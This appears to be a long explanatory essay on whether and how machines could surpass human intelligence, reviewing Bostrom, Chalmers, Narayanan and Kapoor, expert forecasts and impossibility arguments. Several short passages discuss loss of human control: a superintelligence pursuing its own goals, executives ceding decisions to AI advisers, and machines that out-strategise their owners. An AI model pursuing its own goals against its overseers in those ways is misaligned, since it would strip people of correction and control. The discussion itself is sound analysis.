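Population could change even faster. Bostrom's example is uploading, or turning a person into a brain emulation. Copying an upload might take minutes or hours. Without limits on copying, the population could grow until its members were poor again, as Thomas Malthus thought humans always would.

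Population and quality of life also depend on whether artificial minds are conscious, which the word "surpass" leaves open. Uploads would add to the population only if they were conscious; otherwise they would just be software. A trillion conscious uploads would be the largest population in history, and their happiness would matter more than almost anything else.

Other developments could also affect whether machines surpass biological intelligence. If humanity dies out in a pandemic in 2040, machines may never surpass it. But few other developments could plausibly change every other item on the list.

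### Which changes could people not undo?

Extinction is permanent, and some political changes might be as well. Bostrom calls a world order with a single independent decision-maker at the top a "singleton". It could end wars and arms races, but it could also make a bad policy last. In the past, when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A singleton has no outside competitor, and new surveillance and policing technology might protect it from revolt. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and AI might replace those people.

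Expansion into space could also make early choices hard to reverse. Bostrom describes a sphere of technology spreading from Earth at a significant fraction of the speed of light, with the kinds of lives inside it, if any, depending partly on how it started. People who later wanted to change the first probes' instructions would have trouble catching up with them.

Most changes would be much easier to reverse. A hospital can stop using its diagnostic software next month if its doctors still know how to diagnose. But the premise requires only that a few changes be permanent, and it is probably the easiest of the four to accept.

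### The four families of futures

Bostrom groups the possible futures into four families. In **extinction**, humanity dies out without any meaningful successor. In **recurrent collapse**, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. In **plateau**, technology levels off near or somewhat above its current level, and people go on living recognisably human lives. In **posthumanity**, the human condition changes radically. A future counts as posthuman if it meets at least one of Bostrom's criteria, which include a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, a large share of the population with abilities well beyond the present human maximum, or any other change of similar size.

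If machines become superintelligent, most of the probability of plateau and recurrent collapse shifts to extinction and posthumanity. This is partly true by definition, because superintelligence would almost certainly count as a change of that size. Reaching a lower threshold, such as Legg's Minimal AGI, which can do what a typical person can do, has less effect because it is compatible with all four families.

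If machines never surpass humans, a plateau becomes more likely, though Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that it could be permanent. Biological enhancement could still lead to posthumanity. Machines well short of human level could also help preserve a plateau, since one of Bostrom's examples is a stable political system that uses powerful surveillance to prevent change.

The probability of recurrent collapse falls more than that of any other scenario as the forecast period lengthens. If civilisation has a 5% chance in each cycle of either dying out or reaching a posthuman condition, the chance that the pattern continues for a hundred cycles is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%.

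The effect on extinction is less simple, because superintelligence could raise the risk and then lower it. Bostrom describes a view on which creating it would be very dangerous, but a civilisation that survived would have superintelligent planning to protect it from everything else. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. If humanity runs a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, its chance of surviving 10,000 years is

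$$0.999^{10000} \approx 0.00005$$

or about one in 22,000. Now suppose that superintelligence arrives at once, carries a single 10% risk of extinction, and afterwards cuts the yearly risk to one in a million:

$$0.9 \times 0.999999^{10000} \approx 0.89$$

Nearly all of the improvement comes from assuming that the yearly risk falls and stays low. Bensinger and colleagues would reject that assumption for any superintelligence built with present methods, because its planning would serve its own goals. They would also set the 10% figure far higher. Both sides believe that the transition to superintelligence could largely decide how long humanity lasts.

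### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's larger objection is that people pay too much attention to what AI can do and too little to how society adopts it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so it can still be enormously important. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and then organisations and laws have to change. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if the technology itself keeps improving fast.

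Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a slow last stage is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. A smarter AI would not fix this by redesigning itself, because the obstacles are outside the AI. Benefits and harms arise only when AI is deployed, so people get many chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

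Their later essays, collected in *At a glance*, develop the same view. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts. In June 2026 they argued that AI had not replaced software engineers and would not do so. In August they used two case studies to argue that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

They also write that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their position. This is consistent, and it means AI's successes in mathematics do not count against them. Anyone who wants to test their central claim therefore has to watch the economy for a long time.

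One reply is that they do not look far enough ahead to answer Bostrom's question, which covers the whole long run. They say they do not know what comes after the world they describe, and compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution who could usefully think about factories but had no hope of predicting computers. Even a sixty-year transformation, slow for an investor, is very fast by the standards of human history. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but thinks the important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human. The version on the forum LessWrong adds that AI can differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually.

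Another reply is that people might not really be in charge. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan imagines chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI advisers. An executive who approves every recommendation because overruling the AI usually loses money has formal authority but little real control. Competition would push other executives to do the same.

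The deepest disagreement is about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this doesn't look particularly hard. Bensinger and colleagues think nearly the opposite. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, much of the extinction risk disappears and the case for calling the question fundamental gets weaker, though population, space and quality of life still support it. But nobody can yet test either view on a machine that outthinks the people controlling it, so it seems premature to be confident that control is easy.

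### Is the intelligence explosion the wrong thing to discuss?

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writes that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether AI will soon improve itself in a runaway loop, and whether companies should slow down to prevent it. He has become increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion to have.

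Everyday life gives some support to that doubt. In another post on his newsletter, Noahpinion, Smith writes that most people use AI daily, yet they still commute, sit in front of a computer and collect a paycheck. At the time, employment had not changed much and productivity growth was decent but unspectacular. If more intelligence quickly transformed everything, some of the change should be visible by now. But a few years is a short test, and under Narayanan and Kapoor's stages, even a very large change would start this quietly.

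Smith still considers AI important, as his essay about the tiger shows. He objects to centring the discussion on one mechanism, and Bostrom's question does not depend on that mechanism. Bostrom describes an abrupt path and a gradual path to posthumanity, and machines could surpass humans on either. The dispute over whether an explosion will occur matters because a gradual path would give people more time to notice and correct a mistake, though they might not use it.

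### Does it matter more who controls AI?

Other critics think that asking whether AI will surpass humans distracts from the question of who owns it. The software engineer Ian Duncan opens *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026) with a line from the novel *Dune* about people who handed their thinking to machines in the hope of freedom and were enslaved by other people with machines. Duncan worries about cheap AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure and about a handful of companies using fear of superintelligence to lock everyone else out of the technology, neither of which requires a machine smarter than its owner.

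In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) writes that the story of superintelligence comes from "particular corridors of power" and has little to do with scientific consensus, and that the people who promote it most loudly are building the systems they warn about.

That is a good reason to check what AI companies say, but it doesn't show that the story is false. Turing and Good told it decades before anyone was selling AI products.

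The point about ownership is stronger, because for the next few years who controls AI may well matter more than whether it has passed some threshold. But ownership matters more as the machines get better. A monopoly on the best scientists and strategists in the world could produce Bostrom's singleton, a far larger problem than the competition issues raised by a monopoly on a mediocre chatbot. And if machines become better at strategy than their owners, legal ownership may no longer mean control. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a paper from the research organisation RAND addresses both concerns by recommending that the United States keep its options open, both to secure its own advantage and so that humanity survives the transition to superintelligence "with agency".

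### How large an impact do experts expect by 2040?

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. The forecaster Nate Silver devised the scale to rank technologies by their broad effect on society. In the table, "superforecasters" are people with excellent forecasting records, and the bottom row is what remains after subtracting the other three.

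| Level | Technology of the… | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9 | millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 8 | century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower | decade (level 7) | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |

The forecasts had risen since the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the general public's from 7.18 to 7.25. These changes are small, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. But the most common answer among superforecasters changed from technology of the decade to technology of the century.

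The experts' most likely outcome for 2040 is level 8, which corresponds to electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, so this forecast fits their view well. Bostrom's examples of developments that changed the human condition are language, agriculture and "perhaps" the Industrial Revolution, which suggests a threshold near level 9. The experts gave a 35% chance of reaching at least level 9 within fourteen years.

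The scale is less informative about machines surpassing humans than it seems. The same experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Many of them were therefore rating AI that they expected would not yet outperform most professionals.

The experts may also have been too cautious about the pace. In 2025, the median expert in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in the autumn of 2026. That doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, but most people who expected a solution within a year or so would have given a higher chance. LEAP collected its latest answers on AI's impact several months before the problem was solved.

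## Whether machines can surpass human intelligence at all

Forecasters like the LEAP panel assume that a machine could, in principle, do what a human mind does. Since the 1960s, philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists have argued that it could not. The dispute is about whether any machine could match people across the full range of mental tasks and then surpass them, not about individual tasks like chess or arithmetic, where machines overtook people long ago.

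The basic argument that machines could surpass human intelligence starts from the fact that brains are physical systems that produce intelligence. Evolution built them without planning, and nothing suggests that they are as intelligent as a physical system can be. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set this argument out in numbered premises, which makes it easier to see what a sceptic has to deny.

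### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

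"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is a disaster, a lack of interest or active prevention. So the argument is about what people and machines can do if nothing stops them.

Chalmers defends the first premise in two ways. The first is the emulation argument. He claims that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws, and that people will be able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce roughly how the brain behaves. He counts anything that behaves like an intelligent person as AI. Bostrom describes how engineers might build such a simulation. They would preserve a brain, slice it and scan the slices with microscopes. Software would reconstruct the network of neurons from the images and combine it with models of how each type of neuron works,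 and a powerful computer would run the result. With better scans and computers, engineers would need to understand less about how the brain works in order to copy it.

The argument works even if nobody ever emulates a human brain. If such an emulation is possible, then at least one kind of machine with human-level intelligence is possible, and engineers may find an easier kind first.

According to the evolution argument, engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster than evolution did, because they have intelligence and foresight and evolution had neither. The argument is weaker if intelligence required a series of extremely unlikely accidents. Its existence on Earth would then be weak evidence about how hard it is to produce, because observers would exist only on planets where those accidents happened. The need for such accidents would be less of a problem for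 engineers than for a second round of evolution, since engineers have a finished brain to study.

Someone can also deny that the brain is a machine. On one such view, a nonphysical mind affects what the brain does, and engineers might be unable to copy that mind. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this strong form. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

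Whether the second premise holds depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligence all the time, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because a perfect emulation of an average person would only be as intelligent as that person. The AI models of 2026 are built with machine learning, which is extendible, so the premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

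A sceptic could still claim that humans are at or near the upper limit of possible intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached such a limit. Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers don't have. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the brain has to run on the energy a person can get from food.

The third premise is the least secure. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence reaches a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Both series start with a 10% gain, so nobody could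 tell from the first improvement which one was under way.

But even the second series ends above human level. Whether machines can surpass people depends only on the first two premises, and someone who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion can accept both.

Chalmers also gives a version of his argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. It requires one ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of that ability, and other abilities that improve along with it. Whether the others improve is an open question, and AI's uneven progress up to 2026 suggests that they need not.

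### Brains and computers compared

The physical differences are large, and most of them favour machines. The figures below are round numbers.

| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the basic parts | A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second | A processor runs through a few billion cycles a second |
| Speed of signals | Up to about 120 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
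| Size | About 1.4 kg, inside a skull | As large as the owner can afford |
| Power | About 20 watts | About 700 watts for one AI chip; up to around a billion watts for a very large data centre |
| Making another one | About twenty years of growth and education | Minutes |

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that an artificial neuron would be a million times faster than a biological one. That does not make a machine's thinking a million times faster, because the brain's neurons all work at the same time, whereas a chip has to share its circuits among many artificial ones. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a faster mind is not necessarily more intelligent. Speed would still be very useful, because a mind of ordinary ability that ran a thousand times faster than ours could do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

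Faster signals also allow a machine to be bigger than a brain. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second needs about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light in a fibre travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a computer that wide would have no more internal delay than a brain.

Ease of copying is probably the most important advantage. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, takes a terabyte. A fast network connection of 100 gigabits a second can send that in about 80 seconds.

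Brains are much more energy-efficient than computers. A billion-watt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains, though it also serves a huge number of users. This difference matters for cost, but the effect can be small. A machine that needed 10 kilowatts, five hundred times as much as a brain, would use about a dollar's worth of electricity an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Brains are also far from the physical limit of efficiency. At body temperature, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A signal between two neurons uses millions of times more energy, although it also does more than erase a bit.

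None of this shows that anyone can find the right program. In 2010, Chalmers thought software was the main obstacle and nobody had come close to the right algorithms. Estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain are useful for predicting when machines might surpass human intelligence, but whether they can does not depend on these estimates.

### From "possible" to "will happen"

What is possible may never happen, so Bostrom connects the two with what he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that, as long as research and development do not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

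The underlying idea is that decisions about research change the order in which capabilities arrive but have little effect on which ones eventually arrive. Even if nobody funds a technology, general progress in instruments and understanding keeps making it easier to develop, until a tiny effort is enough. Or people reach the same capability by another route. For example, most AI researchers lost interest in neural networks around 1970, and many did again in the 1990s, but the networks came to dominate the field once computers were fast enough and data was plentiful.

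Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology could be consistent with the laws of physics but too difficult for people ever to develop. Or people could be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. The conjecture could also be true but irrelevant, because research might stop.

The word "capability" leaves another gap in the conjecture, because the ability to solve problems need not come from a machine. If biologists bred or engineered people who could solve any problem a superintelligent machine could, humanity would have the capability without the machine. This seems unlikely to keep people from ever building the machine, because brains are slow and hard to copy, and people would want the capability cheaply and in bulk.

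The claim is also hard to test, because it has no deadline and a technology that doesn't exist yet might still arrive. It is best treated as a reason to expect that a feasible and valuable technology will arrive eventually, so people who say it never will have to explain why.

Using the conjecture requires knowing which technologies are possible before anyone can build them. Bostrom recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler calls "theoretical applied science", which uses established physical laws and computer simulation to work out the properties of systems that nobody can build yet. In 1903, for example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation relating a rocket's fuel to its final speed. It showed that a rocket could reach orbit, and the first one did so 54 years later.

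Bostrom admits that the method will not always give a clear yes or no. For machine intelligence, it works well for hardware but badly for algorithms, because the laws of physics don't show how to write a program that thinks. Brain emulation is so prominent in the argument, even though few AI companies work on it, because an emulation would copy its algorithm from the brain.

### Lucas and Penrose: Gödel's theorem

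In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) made the best-known mathematical argument against machine minds. Gödel's theorem seemed to him to prove that minds cannot be explained as machines. The theorem is about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. For any consistent system strong enough for simple arithmetic, one can construct a formula that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove this formula, it would have proved a falsehood. The formula is therefore unprovable in the system, which makes it true.

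The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out how Lucas applies this:

1. The arithmetical claims that a machine produces as true correspond to the theorems of some formal system.
2. That system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce.
3. A human can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the human mind is not that machine.

In 1990, Lucas described this argument as a schema for constructing a disproof. For any machine proposed as a model of the mind, he would find its Gödel sentence.

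The usual objection is to step 3. A person can see that the sentence is true only by knowing that the system is consistent. Without that knowledge, a person can establish only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. Consistency is easy to believe for a small textbook system, but nobody could check it for a system that captured everything a mathematician might ever assert.

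The physicist Roger Penrose tries to get around this with a version of the argument whose steps are quoted in Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that I am sound, meaning that I prove only truths, so F is sound. Adding the assumption that I am F gives a

 system F′, which is also sound. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, but F′ cannot prove it, which contradicts the assumption that F captures my reasoning.

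The premise "I know that I am sound" is doubtful. Even Gottlob Frege, a great logician, spent years on a system for arithmetic that Bertrand Russell found to be inconsistent in 1902. People and AI models both make mistakes, so a theorem about consistent systems does not directly limit what either can come up with.

Chalmers adds that the argument would not rule out AI even if it succeeded. Penrose thinks the brain is a physical system that uses quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, engineers could try to build machines that use the same processes.

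In November 2026, the mathematician Alpöge and the AI model Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof does not affect Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem, because Lucas never denied that machines could prove theorems. It does show that the argument has little to do with performance, since whatever the theorem implies about AI, it did not prevent the two from finding the proof.

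### Dreyfus: skill and the body

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of the time, which tried to represent intelligence as symbols and explicit rules. He argued that most human expertise doesn't involve consulting rules, just as a good driver doesn't consult rules about when to brake. He also argued that people know what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of practical experience.

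Dreyfus seems to have been largely right about hand-written rules. But as Chalmers points out, a brain that does not follow symbolic rules can still be a mechanical system, such as one that works like a neural network, and engineers can build neural networks. Today's AI models learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

Results up to 2026 therefore bear more on Dreyfus's argument than on Lucas's. AI models learned a lot of everyday common sense without bodies, mostly from text, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only an embodied being could acquire it. A defender of Dreyfus could answer that people with bodies wrote the text. The argument also remains plausible for physical skills, since robots still struggle to apply what they learn in simulation to the real world. But that is a reason to expect machines to surpass people at physical work last, and the argument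 doesn't rule out robots, since they have bodies.

### Searle: the Chinese Room

In 1980, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. When people pass in questions written in Chinese, the man looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back answers. The answers are so good that the people outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the man does everything a computer would do.

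Philosophers still disagree about Searle's Chinese room argument, which imagines a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Chalmers holds that a system that duplicates the brain's computational structure, as well as its outputs, would have the important internal features of a mind.

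Whether Searle's objection succeeds hardly matters to whether machines can surpass humans. His Chinese room example assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so it cannot show that a machine would perform worse. Chalmers sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Searle also did not deny that machines can think. Rapaport (2023) notes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that Searle wrote that our bodies and brains are machines. Searle disputed the idea that a program is enough by itself for thought.

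The Chinese Room argument grants from the start that the machine performs perfectly, so no benchmark score or proof could count for or against it. The argument matters most for uploading, because someone who copies their mind into a computer would want to know whether the copy is conscious.

### Landgrebe and Smith: complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. According to a 2022 summary of the first edition by the University at Buffalo, where Smith teaches, they argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them run on a computer. The second edition keeps this core argument.

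The argument also depends on a premise that Rapaport's reconstruction makes explicit, that the *only* way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. This is the easiest premise to reject, because chess engines play chess without emulating grandmasters and aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university, focuses on the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, which would break the laws of physics. They also mention the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof about AI. Rapaport distinguishes between the claim that we know of no mathematical method for modelling complex systems and the claim that no such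 method exists. Landgrebe and Smith give evidence for the first claim but conclude the second. To support the second, they appeal to the authority of famous physicists who thought that the necessary revolution in mathematics would never come.

Rapaport also questions why a model would have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. People cope with a complicated world with partial models that ignore nearly all of it, and a machine could do the same.

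Their best point is that small errors in a model of a complex system grow exponentially, so the model soon departs from reality. This is true of weather simulations, which diverge from the real weather within a couple of weeks, but the storms they simulate are still realistic. Similarly, an emulation of somebody's brain might soon have different thoughts from the original, and so fail to predict that person, but it could still be intelligent.

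Recent AI results bear directly on this argument because the first edition made a testable claim. Rapaport reports that Landgrebe and Smith called it impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. AI models have not met the full standard of "any" conversation, but they now handle so many kinds so well that it is hard to believe the data is out of reach. Landgrebe's answer, according to *Show Notes for Episode 3*, which accompanies a podcast interview with him, is that language models absorb surface regularities and produce persuasive language without grasping meaning in open contexts. This could mean that the models will fail at certain tasks, in which case those tasks should be named, or that they will succeed without real understanding, in which case the argument has become Searle's.

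### Van Rooij and colleagues: learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most technical argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that cognition may be a form of computation, and that human-like AI is therefore possible in principle. But they claim to prove formally that building it is "intractable", meaning that the time and data required grow so fast with the complexity of the situations the AI must handle that no realistic effort could succeed.

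They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and free access to any machine learning method, present or future. The data consists of pairs, each with a situation and something a human might do in it, drawn from a distribution called $\mathcal{D}$. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that does better than guessing:

$$p(n) \ge g + \epsilon(n)$$

In this formula, $n$ measures how complex the situations are, $p(n)$ is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation, and $g$ is the probability that a random guess would. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The program has to beat random guessing by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which can be small but must not shrink too quickly as situations get more complex. Dr. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time.

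The proof works by contradiction. It starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The task is to tell, from samples of a distribution, whether a short, efficient program can predict it perfectly or no short program can do noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, one could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. The answer would be "perfect" if the program beat guessing and "chance" if it didn't. That would solve an intractable problem quickly, so the fast method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

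Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the argument is flawed because the symbol $\mathcal{D}$ changes meaning. It stands for human behaviour in the description of the problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently, including ones that look like the output of a code designed to be unbreakable. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew, but not that human behaviour is one of those that no fast method can learn.

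Guerzhoy points out that the mathematics would stay the same if one replaced human behaviour with the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition. It would then "prove" that no computer can learn to classify those photographs, which computers have done well since 2012, or even to tell bright images from dark ones. Real data has structure, and a learning method that suits the structure can succeed where a blind search would take far too long. For instance, children learn to behave like humans from a few years of examples, presumably because their brains start out suited to the task.

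Guerzhoy thinks there are fundamental barriers to proving that learning human behaviour is intractable, starting with the need to define "human-like" precisely. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that it is tractable, and nobody else has shown this either.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that impressive AI is what they would expect, because its likeness to humans disappears under rigorous testing. The theorem is about how difficulty grows with complexity, so AI results cannot refute it, but they do make it less plausible that the theorem describes human behaviour. The formula's standard is extremely low, since nearly every random string of letters is gibberish, and models that hold long conversations in fluent English beat guessing by an enormous margin.

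The theorem is also about *imitating* humans, which a machine need not do to surpass them. A machine could design better engines and prove harder theorems than anyone while behaving nothing like a person. Chess engines have beaten people for decades while playing in an inhuman style.

### Reasons it might be possible but never happen

Even if the impossibility arguments fail, machines could still remain below human level forever. Bostrom examines what could keep technology on a permanent plateau and sets demanding conditions that each explanation must meet. Some of these conditions are stricter than this question requires, because his plateau must also block every other route to a radically different human condition, such as biotechnology.

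One possible reason machines might never surpass human intelligence is that the engineering is too complex. Bostrom argues that many difficult steps would not be enough to prevent it, since people could take them one at a time, however long that took. Every route would have to require an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that nobody could build by trial and error or assemble from separately tested parts. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety mechanisms add complexity and create new ways to fail, which is a reason to take such barriers seriously. Hiring more guards, for instance, raises the chance that one of them is working for the thieves. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has argued that software has already run into such a barrier.

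Bostrom thinks complexity barriers are unlikely to block all three of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, as a plateau would require. A barrier to AI alone would be enough to keep machines behind humans. But machine learning is itself a form of trial and error, and neural networks tolerate small errors well. A complexity barrier may still lie ahead, perhaps in making AI reliable enough to work without people, but progress up to 2026 shows little sign of one.

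People might also decide to stop. Chalmers considers this sort of defeater the most likely, but Bostrom lists four difficulties. Enough people would have to turn against a process of innovation that looks unstoppable. Their decision would have to bind every country and underground group, and it would have to last for tens of thousands of years or longer. The means of enforcement, such as mind control or total surveillance, must also not change the human condition so much that the plateau ends anyway.

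The last difficulty does not apply if the question is only whether machines will surpass us. A world government that watched everyone to prevent AI might well end the human condition as we know it, but machines would still not have surpassed us. The other three difficulties remain. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent such AI, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. A temporary slowdown, of the kind people were proposing in 2026, is much easier to imagine than a permanent ban, but it would only delay such AI.

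Finally, a catastrophe could happen before machines surpass human intelligence. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at 30%, based partly on a controversial argument about probability, and that the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the 21st century. Bostrom warns that these estimates may be more alarming than typical opinion, because people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it.

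The risk of extinction matters more the longer machines take to surpass human intelligence. If Leslie's risk is spread evenly over time, the chance of extinction in the next fifty years is about 3.5%. On Rees's figure, it is about 29%. Part of either risk may come from AI itself, and superintelligent machines that wiped out humanity would already have surpassed human intelligence.

A catastrophe that people survive would probably only delay machines that surpass human intelligence. Bostrom thinks humanity could recover even from a pandemic that killed 95% of the population, and finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse from which survivors could never rebuild. Repeated collapses could prevent such machines forever only if every advanced civilisation collapsed before building them, no collapse killed everyone, and no civilisation had a realistic chance of avoiding its collapse.

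## What can be known in advance about a distant event

It would be useful to know in advance whether and when machines will surpass human intelligence, though some people doubt that anyone needs to know. In *Nanotechnology and Societal Transformation*, a paper for a US government workshop in 2000, Crow and Sarewitz called predicting the future of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) "an impossible task". They thought US science policy rested partly on the belief that people can't prepare for innovation because they can't predict it, and they dismissed this belief as "irrelevant". In their view, preparation requires a base of knowledge, the ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and institutions that can adapt in time.

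Bostrom replied that everything on this list relies on prediction. Experience helps only if its lessons will still apply, and attention to the present helps only if present trends continue or give some other clue to what comes next. Building a resilient institution requires predicting which kind will be resilient.

The reply is right, but it exaggerates how much the two sides disagree. Bostrom presents Crow and Sarewitz as calling predictability irrelevant, whereas they wrote that preparation does not require *accurate* prediction. They also make predictions in the same paper. They suggest that the first useful nanotechnologies may be sensors. If sensors can show who is going to fall ill, insurers will want that information, and spreading risk across a large population might no longer work. This is a conditional prediction ("if x is done, y will result"), and Bostrom lists such predictions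 among the things people should get better at.

The remaining disagreement is about how much accuracy people need, which depends on the decision. Suppose a town can spend $1 million on a flood wall that would prevent $50 million of damage. The wall is worth building if the chance of such a flood during its lifetime is above 2%. The town needs to know whether the chance is closer to 0.1% or 10%, but not the year of the flood. If the wall takes ten years to build, the town must start at least ten years before the flood.

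Adapting quickly works well for changes that are slow or easy to reverse. Bostrom worries about traps that people could avoid only by foreseeing them. Losing control of machines that are better at strategy than their owners could be one.

### Degrees of predictability

Bostrom treats predictability as a matter of degree. At the extreme, a person would know exactly which future will happen. Nobody knows that much about machine intelligence, but people can still know something about its future.

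Forecasters can rule out some scenarios. For example, nobody will surpass human intelligence by running AIXI, the ideal agent in Legg and Hutter's theory, because no computer can run it. Forecasters can also judge some futures more probable than others. Bostrom says that computers will probably get faster, materials stronger and medicine better at curing diseases.

A person can criticise other people's forecasts without having one of their own. Someone who gives HLMI a 60% chance by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2050 has made a mistake whatever happens, since anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The seventy-year gap between the AI researchers' combined forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labour is a subtler problem, but we can already tell from it that at least one of those forecasts must be far off.

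A distant event can be easier to predict than a near one. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller who could be in any number of places one hour into her journey, but who will predictably be at her destination after five. Astronomers can be surer about what the Sun will do in five billion years than anyone can be about the next close election.

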